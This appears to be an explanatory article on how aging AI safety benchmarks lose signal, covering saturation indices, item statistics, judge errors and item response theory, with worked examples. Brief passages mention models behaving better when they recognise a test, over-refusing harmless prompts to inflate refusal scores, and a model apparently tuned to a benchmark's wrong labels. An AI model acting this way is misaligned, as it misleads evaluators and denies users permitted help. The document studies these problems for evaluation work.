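# Measuring how much of an aging safety benchmark still carries signal

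## What it means for a safety benchmark to lose signal

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, called items, used to compare how safely AI models behave or how dangerous their abilities are. A tester runs a model on every item, marks each response as a pass or a fail, and usually publishes the share of items the model passed, called the headline score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and some also use them to decide which safeguards the model needs.

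A safety benchmark loses signal as models improve because they all pass more of the items, and an item that every model passes cannot help distinguish between them. This loss is not visible in the headline score, which is computed the same way as before and is often higher than ever.

### Items, models and the response matrix

HarmBench is a collection of 400 prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of language models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on it. They took the data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages scores across five safety datasets. HELM Safety uses two language models as judges, and each grades every response on a five-point rubric. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only when both judges gave it full marks. Two items dropped out under this rule, which left a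 response matrix, a table with one row for each of the 81 models, one column for each of the 398 remaining items, and a pass or fail in every cell. A more lenient rule would turn some fails into passes and move the scores closer to the maximum.

The models in the rows form the cohort. In the invented matrix below, 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Headline score |
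|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Models that pass | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |

Every model passes items 1 and 2, so these items add the same two passes to each row. Removing them would leave the order of the models unchanged, but model E would fall from 33% to 0% and model A from 83% to 75%, widening the gap between them from 50 points to 75. Items that every model passes therefore raise the headline scores and shrink the differences between models.

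Averaging also hides which items a model fails. Models A and B both score 83%, but A fails item 6 and B fails item 5. If item 5 asks for a phishing email and item 6 asks for help with a weapon, few people would call the two models equally safe.

### Signal for which models, and for what decision

Item 4 separates models A, B and C from models D and E. Suppose D and E are old models that nobody uses any more, and the tester wants to compare only A, B and C. All three pass items 1 to 4, so item 4 no longer carries signal, even though the item itself hasn't changed. Only two of the six items still do. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build a general model on this point in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, an item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models. Those models all pass items far below that level and all fail items far above it, so neither kind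 of item carries signal.

The same holds for saturation, when the best models score near the benchmark's ceiling and can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation relative to the top models of the day, by default the best five, and reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. If the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation instead, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Besides HarmBench, HELM Safety contains three datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the mean pass rate on each is between 0.92 and 0.94. Stewart and colleagues treat these three as saturated for the models on that leaderboard, but add that the datasets may still measure weaker models well.

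Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) stress in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies, that no particular score marks saturation. It depends on the cohort, the uncertainty of the scores and the testing protocol. Some protocols allow 30 attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten will then pass about 96% of the time, if the attempts are independent, so the benchmark reaches its ceiling long before a version that allows a single attempt.

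Whether a benchmark still works depends on which models are being tested and what decision the score is meant to inform. A refusal test that every leading model passes cannot rank those models, but it can still catch a new model whose safety training went wrong, or an old one that a customer has retrained carelessly, because such a model would fail items that its peers pass.

### Refusal tests and dangerous-capability tests

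A model passes an item on a refusal test by declining a harmful request, and on a truthfulness test by giving a true answer where a false one was tempting. At the ceiling of either test, all models look safe, but they may look safer than they are.

In dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, low scores are reassuring, because a pass means that the model did the dangerous thing or a stand-in for it, such as breaking into a practice computer system or planning how to obtain a virus. The stand-in is normally easier than the real task, so if a model fails at it, the developer can rule the danger out. A test that every model fails is therefore still useful for this purpose, though it cannot rank models. Once every model passes, developers can no longer use the test to rule out the danger, although success on the stand-in does not prove that a model is dangerous in practice.

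Both ceilings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic had written new, more complex tests of the model's safeguards because the older ones "were nearing saturation". In capability testing, the model solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its current cyber benchmarks to track progress.

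The consequences were more serious for autonomous research, where Anthropic has to judge whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Low enough test scores would have ruled this out, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the threshold. Anthropic still ruled it out, mainly based on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. That may well have been the right call, but it rested on weaker evidence than a failed test, and outsiders can check it less easily.

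By September 2026, tests for other risks had the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic concluded from these results and the rest of its biological testing that the model "may" have crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and it applied the matching protections. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. When a capability test is saturated, a developer can assume the danger or suspend judgement, but can no longer use the test to rule the danger out.

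### Two causes of decline

A benchmark can lose signal because models have become too capable for its items. The items are still exactly as hard for a model of a given ability as they were three years ago, but the models that people now want to compare are all well above the level the items test. The old items remain good measures of small or weak models, and scores from different years remain comparable.

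A benchmark can also lose signal because the properties of its items change. The usual example is a question whose answer has entered the training data. A new model may then pass without the ability the question was written to measure, which makes the question easier than it was for older models. Anthropic had this concern about a mathematics competition on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79%. Psychometricians, who study mental testing, call this kind of change item parameter drift. Esposito and Zhang also count developers tuning their models to a benchmark's format or scoring rule as a source of drift. A model may also behave better on a test than it would elsewhere if it recognises that it is being tested.

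If models have outgrown an item, harder items of the same sort will restore the signal. If the item has leaked, its results are misleading even for weak models, because a small model can memorise an answer as well as a large one. A score of 90% this year is then no longer comparable to 90% before the leak. If a refusal benchmark leaks, for example, a model might decline the published prompts but comply when someone rewords them.

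Both causes can affect the same benchmark, and in Esposito and Zhang's model they compound. An item that is fully exposed or far too easy contributes no signal, even if it is ideal in the other respect. Since either cause raises the headline score, the score alone cannot show which one is responsible.

### Reading the failures instead of the passes

Suppose one model answers 95% of harmful prompts safely and another answers 99% safely. The scores look close, but the first model fails five times as often, on 5% of prompts rather than 1%. If each model received a million harmful requests much like those in the benchmark, the first would give 50,000 unsafe answers and the second 10,000. As scores approach 100%, smaller gains produce the same relative drop in failures. For example, going from 99% to 99.8% adds less than one point but again cuts failures to a fifth.

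Gaps of this kind occur in practice. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an online summary of it gives the results in *Section 8*. The new model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of the requests that broke the company's rules, compared with about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is 1.4 points, but it means the newer model failed more than two and a half times as often.

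Failure rates near the ceiling need careful interpretation because they rest on few events. If two models score 95% and 99% on 100 prompts, the difference is five failures against one, which chance can easily produce. On 5,000 prompts, the same scores mean 250 failures against 50, a difference too large to be chance. The failure rate also doesn't distinguish rude jokes from working instructions for a weapon. Comparing failure rates is less useful near the ceiling of dangerous-capability tests, because a model that completes 98% of the tasks is almost as worrying as one that completes them all.

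### Solved task or blunt instrument

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because top scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark that measures a clearly defined ability may mean that models have mastered the task. Alternatively, the benchmark may have too few items, or items that are too easy, to detect the remaining differences between models. Saturated scores are equally consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

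Harder items are the most direct source. On Cybench, according to *Section 3* of the same summary, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the challenges at the first attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Nobody should conclude that hacking is a solved task at which the two models with perfect scores are equal. Claude Opus 4.6 managed only 66% on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. (Anthropic described that benchmark as saturated too, which stretches the word, given that a third of the tasks remained unsolved.)

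HELM Safety offers a similar comparison for refusal. The models that pass 92% to 94% of the items in three of its datasets pass only 67% on HarmBench. This counts against the view that they have mastered refusal, but some of the gap may reflect a difference in the behaviour tested rather than in difficulty. A quarter of the HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed ask for copyrighted text, and a model that recites a song lyric is not necessarily more willing to help with a cyberattack.

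A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too readily. One that refused everything would score 100% on a test made up solely of harmful prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework that generates new safety tests, gave Qwen 3.5 models safety scores of 98% to 99%, but the same models answered only 78% to 84% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Across the models tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A refusal test is presumably meant to measure whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which it can't do unless it includes both.

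Where harder items do not yet exist, responses may still hold evidence that is lost when they are only marked pass or fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past releases in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It took the items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, and tested whether the correct solutions of 16 newer models to those items could predict how the newer models would do on the remaining, harder items. The newer models were identical by pass marks alone, so the best available guess was the average ability of the earlier models. Using a language model to compare solutions in pairs cut the squared error of that guess by a factor of 5.3.

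Models that tied on the easy items were therefore not equally capable, and how they solved those items partly revealed the difference. The method was much less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did no better than the simple guess in four of ten periods. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025.

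## First checks on the scores and on the individual items

Reading whole solutions requires access to the responses, and outsiders often have only a leaderboard. With its top five scores and the number of items, they can still roughly check whether the best models remain distinguishable. Anyone with the response matrix can also find the items that no longer separate models and those that never worked properly.

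### A saturation index from published scores

A score is an average over a limited set of items, and it would come out slightly differently on another set of the same kind. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between top models with this chance variation. For a model that scores s on n items, they estimate the standard error, which is the typical size of the variation, as

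SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

The exponent α controls how much a benchmark's size reduces its calculated error. At α = 1, the formula is the textbook one for a proportion. The default, α = 0.5, replaces the number of items with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. At α = 1, the largest would have almost no error, and even a tiny gap in scores would count as a clear separation.

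The remaining steps use the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

1. SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )
2. R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap
3. index = exp(−R²)

The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows to several times its error. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 and above very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

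Suppose a refusal benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best scores 95%. At α = 0.5, the 400 items count as 20, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 20), or 5.8 points. Dividing the 3-point gap by this error gives R = 0.52, which corresponds to an index of 0.76. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α.

| α | Items counted | Error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
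|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25.9 points | 0.12 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.8 points | 0.52 | 0.76 | high |
| 1 | 400 | 1.3 points | 2.32 | 0.005 | very low |

The same scores therefore get opposite labels. At α = 1, the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The best model fails 8 items and the fifth-best fails 20, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. A user who took "high saturation" to mean that these models are equally safe would probably be wrong.

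That does not make α = 1 the correct setting. The textbook formula leaves out variation between runs, mistakes by the judge and near-duplicate items, all of which add error. But it also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. Because both models answered the same items, the gap is usually more certain than the formula suggests. The default of 0.5 is a compromise between benchmarks of very different sizes and was not derived from measured error.

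Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice of α matters. When they changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore suitable for ranking benchmarks, or for following one benchmark over time at a fixed α, but its labels are too unstable to justify a decision. Anyone who publishes the index should state α and report each model's number of failures alongside it.

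The index also does not account for how close the top models are to the ceiling, so it cannot be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score around 79%.

### Findings from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks to see which properties are associated with saturation. They reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added some from highly cited papers and some of types that were still scarce, such as multilingual benchmarks. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, format and known flaws.

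At α = 0.5, 29 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Raising α lowers the index of every benchmark whose top models are not tied, so fewer would fall in these bands at α = 1.

Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but with this many properties and only 60 benchmarks, a regression can fit chance patterns in the sample.

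Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items. With 800 items instead of 400, the scores of 98% and 95% would give an index of 0.68, which counts as moderate. More items do help to separate models, but that follows from basic statistics, and the correlation adds little.

Private test sets gave no visible protection against saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample has 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out even a sizeable benefit. Still, a modest effect would not be surprising, since hiding the items makes them harder to memorise but doesn't stop models from becoming too capable for them. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts resisted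 saturation better than others of similar age, which is the most encouraging result for designers, although these groups are also small.

The sample includes few safety benchmarks. Among them are AIR-Bench 2024, whose prompts follow risk categories from regulations and company policies, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The sample does not include HarmBench or any test of dangerous capabilities, so the averages may not apply to either kind of safety test. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, a gap of 6.7 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models, and an index of 0.55. Akhtar and colleagues describe that gap as larger than the uncertainty, but their standard error for it is 8.6 points. At α = 1, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the index would be close to zero.

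### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival measure that draws on more models and more kinds of evidence. It rates 158 benchmarks using the scores that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The rating gives nearly equal weight to discrimination, anti-saturation and impact. Discrimination combines the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. Anti-saturation measures how far scores fall below the maximum, with more weight on capable models and a small adjustment for the projected trend over the next 30 days. Impact measures how widely the developers of capable models report the benchmark.

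The rating accounts for the room left at the top, so unlike the saturation index, it can distinguish a benchmark with scores bunched at 98% from one with scores bunched at 40%. It also agrees with common opinion, since seven benchmarks that most researchers consider saturated averaged 0.225, while five that developers still use for leading models averaged 0.605. Zhu and colleagues rightly call this agreement face validity, because no independent measure of benchmark health exists to test the rating against.

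The discrimination part can count very small differences as real when models score near the ceiling. If all models score between 95% and 98%, the range is 3 points and the threshold for a real difference is 0.06 points. On a 400-item test, one item is worth 0.25 points, so two models that differ by one item count as separated. HumanEval, a coding test on the list of saturated benchmarks, gets a perfect mark for the share of model pairs it separates, based on four models.

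Impact is also a questionable ingredient, because wide use is no evidence that a test still carries signal. The mathematics competition AIME 2025 ranks 16th of 158, partly because so many developers report it, although scores on it have very little room left to rise. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic language, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT. Safety researchers still used it widely after 2024. Someone who runs a safety benchmark would do better to look at the first two parts separately and ignore the total.

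### Choosing the models and repeating the runs

Neither index shows which items have stopped working. The tester needs a response matrix to find them, and must first decide which models to include in it.

Every statistic about an item depends on the cohort of models tested, as item 4 of the invented matrix showed. The tester therefore needs several of today's leading models to find out which items still separate them. Finding faulty items requires a wider range of models, because a fault often shows only when weak models do better on an item than strong ones.

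If ten of thirty models are variants of the same base model, the answer patterns they share are counted ten times, which distorts the results. To prevent this, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, selected 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, avoiding any pair whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

A single run per item can also mislead, because most models' responses vary from run to run. If five identical models each refuse a harmful prompt 80% of the time, the probability that all five refuse in one run is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. About two times in three, the item will show a difference between models that are the same. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 20 responses for each model and item, which would measure an 80% refusal rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Running a whole benchmark 20 times is expensive,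 but a tester can repeat only the items on which the leading models disagree, as long as the repeats replace the original result regardless of the outcome.

The tester should also leave a cell blank when the model's response is empty, and compare models only on items that all of them answered. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared the results with the published ones item by item. On one benchmark, one model's published responses were empty and had scored zero, but the new run produced text. On a refusal test, the same fault could raise the score instead, since a judge may well grade an empty response as safe.

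Missing results are rarely random. If a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous prompts before they reach the model, the missing items are the ones that matter most. Whether a blocked prompt counts as a pass depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test the model or the whole product, and the tester should decide which before looking at the results.

### Errors by the judge

On most refusal tests, another language model decides whether each response passes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, notes that "a judge score is not a property of the target model alone".

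Judge errors can distort the statistics of individual items even when they hardly affect the ranking of models. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts in Bengali, had a second model regrade all 15,822 responses. The share graded unsafe fell from 53.6% to 50.0%, and the ranking of the tested models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). But the kappa of 0.787 between the two judges implies that they disagreed on about 11% of responses, or roughly 1,700. These disagreements largely cancel out in a model's average, but each item has only one response per model, so a few of them can completely change an item's statistics.

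When scores are near the ceiling, judge errors can distort even the averages. Suppose a model gives 990 safe and 10 unsafe responses, and the judge flags every unsafe one but also 3% of the safe ones. The judge will record about 40 failures, of which about 30 are false. Requiring two judges to agree on a pass, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench, catches more unsafe responses, but it also lets either judge fail a safe response alone.

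Judges also make more errors on some kinds of items than on others, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular group of items. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges reliably recognise refusals, but that the judge from JailbreakBench, a test of attacks on safeguards, gave an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1 to responses that agreed to help and then offered nothing useful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge that did well on ordinary harmful responses may do little better than chance in adversarial testing, where prompts try to defeat the safeguards.

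Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose testing an LLM judge in two stages. They first check whether its ratings stay stable under trivial changes to its instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. A judge passes if a measure of the consistency of its ratings varies by less than 10% across these versions, and if at least 70% of the variation in its estimates of quality reflects real differences instead of estimation error. They compare its ratings with those of people only if it passes. This order makes sense because agreement with people means little if a misplaced line break can change it. Choi and colleagues tested judges of text and image quality, not safety judges, and took their thresholds from conventions in other fields, so safety testers have more reason to adopt the procedure than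 the thresholds.

### Three statistics for each item

Three numbers calculated from the matrix describe how each item behaves. They come from classical test theory, the branch of psychometrics that works directly with observed scores.

An item's pass rate, p, is the share of models that pass it. (Psychometricians often call this the item's difficulty, although a higher value means an easier item.) The variance across models is p(1 − p), which is zero when all models pass or all fail and peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass. Multiplying the variance by the square of the number of models gives the number of pairs in which one model passes the item and the other fails.

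The item–rest correlation indicates whether an item separates models in the same direction as the rest of the test. To compute it, the tester counts how many of the other items each model passes and correlates these counts with the models' passes and fails on the item. The tester leaves the item out of the counts because it would otherwise correlate with itself. The result lies between −1 and 1.

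The table applies all three to the invented matrix of five models and six items.

| Item | Models that pass | Pass rate | Variance | Pairs separated (of 10) | Item–rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.24 | 6 | 0.76 |
| 5 | A | 0.2 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.20 |
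| 6 | B | 0.2 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.20 |

Models A to E pass 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the items other than item 4, respectively. Models A, B and C, which pass item 4, average 3.67 on the other items, while models D and E, which fail it, average 2.5. The stronger models are therefore the ones that pass item 4, and the correlation between passing it and the number of other items passed is 0.76.

Items 5 and 6 have low correlations because A and B, the two best models, each fail the item that the other passes. Neither item is necessarily flawed, since they may measure different things.

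These numbers depend on both the item and the group of models tested. Jiang and colleagues computed them for 567 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. They warn against comparing pass rates between the two tests because the models differ. Many MMLU-Pro questions were still very easy for the newer models, but fewer had low or negative correlations than in MMLU.

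To examine an item in more detail than its correlation allows, they also sorted the models into six equal groups by their scores on the rest of the test and plotted each group's pass rate on the item. For an MMLU question with a correlation of 0.84, the pass rate rose steadily from the weakest group to the strongest. For two other questions, with correlations near or below zero, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on the question.

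The correlation is unreliable when the cohort is small. If the judge wrongly gives model E, the weakest, a pass on item 6, the item's correlation drops from 0.20 to −0.48. Even with 30 models, an item unrelated to the rest of the test will often have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction by chance. A low correlation is therefore only a reason to read the item.

### Wrong labels and unreliable judges

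Suppose the tester has labelled item 4 the wrong way round, so that every correct response counts as a fail. Then D and E pass it, and A, B and C fail. The counts on the other items stay the same, so the correlation changes sign, from 0.76 to −0.76.

A judge that errs at random weakens the correlation instead. If it flips a share e of the grades on an item, the covariance between the item and the rest of the test is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 2e. With one grade in ten wrong, item 4's correlation would fall to about 0.61. With half the grades wrong, it would average about zero, and with all of them wrong, the label would be fully reversed.

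A negative correlation is suspicious only if all the items are assumed to measure one underlying ability, as *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Anyone who summarises a model by its average score makes this assumption. If it holds, the chance of passing each item rises with that ability, and two quantities that both rise with a third cannot be negatively correlated except by accident. A clearly negative value therefore means that either the item is faulty or the benchmark measures more than one thing.

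The second possibility is realistic for safety benchmarks, which often combine very different harms. There may also be a real reason why a strong model fails an item that a weak model passes. If a harmful request is written in code, a weak model may "refuse" only because it cannot read it, while a strong model may read it and comply. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 capability and safety benchmarks, shows that total scores can hide such differences. For three pairs of benchmarks, the models' total scores were correlated, but their results on individual items fitted two separate abilities better than a shared one.

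Even so, the simple check finds many real errors. Truong and colleagues used this kind of correlation to pick out suspect questions in nine capability and safety benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions they reviewed. Such errors can change conclusions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second after a revision removed invalid questions.

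Land and Bikel ran the largest recent audit, which covered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks that test factual answers or the choice of the better response. For each item, they compared two explanations of the results: that stronger models increasingly pick the labelled answer, or that they increasingly reject it. They fitted both with a form of item response theory, which the next section explains. Of the 200 items that looked most suspect under this comparison, 95% had wrong labels. The plain item–rest correlation did equally well on its first 100 items, 98% of which had wrong labels, so it is good enough for someone who can review only that many. Of its first 200 items, 88% had wrong labels.

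These percentages may be inaccurate because Land and Bikel did not have experts check every label. They used a strong language model to decide which labels were wrong, based on the verdicts of several other strong models. If leading models share a misconception, both the audit and this check on it would mark a correct label as wrong. For a refusal benchmark, people should make the final decision, because models from different companies may have learned the same excessive caution.

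Some of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules that marked a response as correct because of how it was produced. Others were carried over from older datasets, and some belonged to items with no single best answer. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) identifies two other problems, faulty grading and items that test an unintended skill. Its method measures how well each item's results can be predicted from those of other items, and it works when few models have been tested on thousands of items. Hardy and colleagues note that it finds items that do not fit with the rest but cannot identify the cause.

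On a refusal benchmark, the correct response to each prompt is usually assumed to be refusal. If a prompt only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, a sensible model will answer it and fail, while a crude one will refuse and pass. The typical fault in a dangerous-capability test is a task that nobody can complete. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Such faults in a hacking benchmark would make models look less dangerous than they are.

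The correlations miss two kinds of error. A judge that scores the same model unfairly on every item, for example because of that model's style, makes the items correlate with each other, so the correlations look good even though the scores are wrong. The correlations also can't reveal wrong labels on items that every model passes, because those items have no correlation. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, or 8%, because every generative model gave the same answer. Most were items that all the models got right, and a large share came from safety subsets. An old refusal benchmark probably contains many such items, and the only way to check their labels is to read them. Items that all models fail are few enough to read in full, and they are worth reading because unanimous failure is often a sign of a wrong label.

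Faulty items can still be useful, because a model that keeps agreeing with wrong labels may have learned the benchmark itself. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score responses agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether its training data had included the items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

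### Sharing results item by item

All these checks require the response matrix, but developers usually publish only averages. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* could include just 37 of its 56 benchmarks in the item-level analysis. Recreating the matrix means paying to run every model on every item again, and some older models are no longer available.

Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, is a common format and public repository for evaluation results. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregate results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Reproducing these results would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Each entry records who ran the test and with what settings, and contributors can attach a file with the result on every item. OpenEval, a repository maintained by Jiang and colleagues, specializes in item-level results and holds more than eight million responses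 to 225,000 items from 64 datasets.

The settings matter because they can change a score considerably. Reported MMLU scores for the model LLaMA 65B range from 48.8 to 63.7, depending on the software that ran the test. Yet many contributors don't report their settings. Averaged over the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever, only 23% of entries state the temperature, which controls how much a model's responses vary. Item files are also optional, so the repository's size is a poor guide to how many benchmarks someone could analyse in this way.

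Some researchers oppose publishing test items because the items may end up in training data, and would rather encrypt them or keep them behind a controlled interface. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours those who already hold the data, and that open results help others detect leaks. Their reply is less convincing for safety benchmarks, where the responses may contain usable instructions for causing harm.

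However, a benchmark's owner can avoid most of this conflict, because the statistics in this section can be computed from a table of item numbers, model names, and pass or fail results. The table reveals neither the prompts nor the responses. Outsiders can use it to identify suspect items, and the owner can then show the wording of those few to reviewers in confidence.

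## Estimating how informative each item is with item response theory

Pass rates and item–rest correlations describe how an item behaved in one cohort, but they don't show how well it would separate models stronger or weaker than most of that cohort. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods that psychometricians developed for human exams, is designed to estimate this separation. It places models and items on one scale and predicts each pass or fail from the distance between them. IRT uses the same response matrix as the simpler statistics but needs many more models. With too few, its estimates look precise but are mostly noise.

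### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The usual version gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that the model passes the item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises from there. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if a = 2, but only 62% if a = 0.5. On a refusal benchmark, a higher θ means the model refuses more, and a difficult item is a harmful request that even fairly strict models tend to grant.

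The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the software has to fix the scale by convention. It often sets the cohort's mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of θ = 2 is then two standard deviations above that cohort's mean. Abilities from two separate fits are therefore not comparable unless something links the scales.

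Notation also differs between papers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702 inside the formula, so a discrimination of 1 in their paper equals 1.7 here. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, write aθ + b instead of a(θ − b), so a high b means an easy item.

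### From item information to the standard error

An item's information measures how much its result narrows the estimate of a model's ability:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is the square of the curve's slope, aP(1 − P), divided by the variance of a single pass or fail, P(1 − P). Where the curve is steep, a small difference in ability changes the chance of passing a great deal, and a larger variance makes that change harder to detect. Information peaks at a²/4, where ability equals difficulty, and falls towards zero on both sides.

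A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is one over the square root of that sum. The table shows this calculation for three items and two models, one of average ability (θ = 0) and one well above average (θ = 2).

| Item | a | b | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Chance of passing at θ = 2 | Information at θ = 2 |
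|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, easy | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Blunt, easy | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.05 |
| Sharp, hard | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 50% | 1.00 |
| All three | | | | 1.13 | | 1.12 |

From θ = 0 to θ = 2, the sharp, easy item loses 93% of its information, and the sharp, hard item gains the same amount. The items are the same for both models, so these changes come only from the difference in ability. Since the gain offsets the loss, the standard error is 0.94 for both models. Without the hard item, the standard error would rise from 0.97 to 2.89. The blunt item loses little because it had little information to begin with, but above about θ = 2.2 it is more informative than the sharp, easy one.

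Suppose a benchmark has 100 items like the sharp, easy one. Models at θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 would pass about 50% and 73% of them, and the gap in ability would be more than three times its standard error. Models at θ = 2 and θ = 2.5 are just as far apart, but they would pass 98% and 99%, and the standard error of the gap (0.72) would exceed the gap (0.5).

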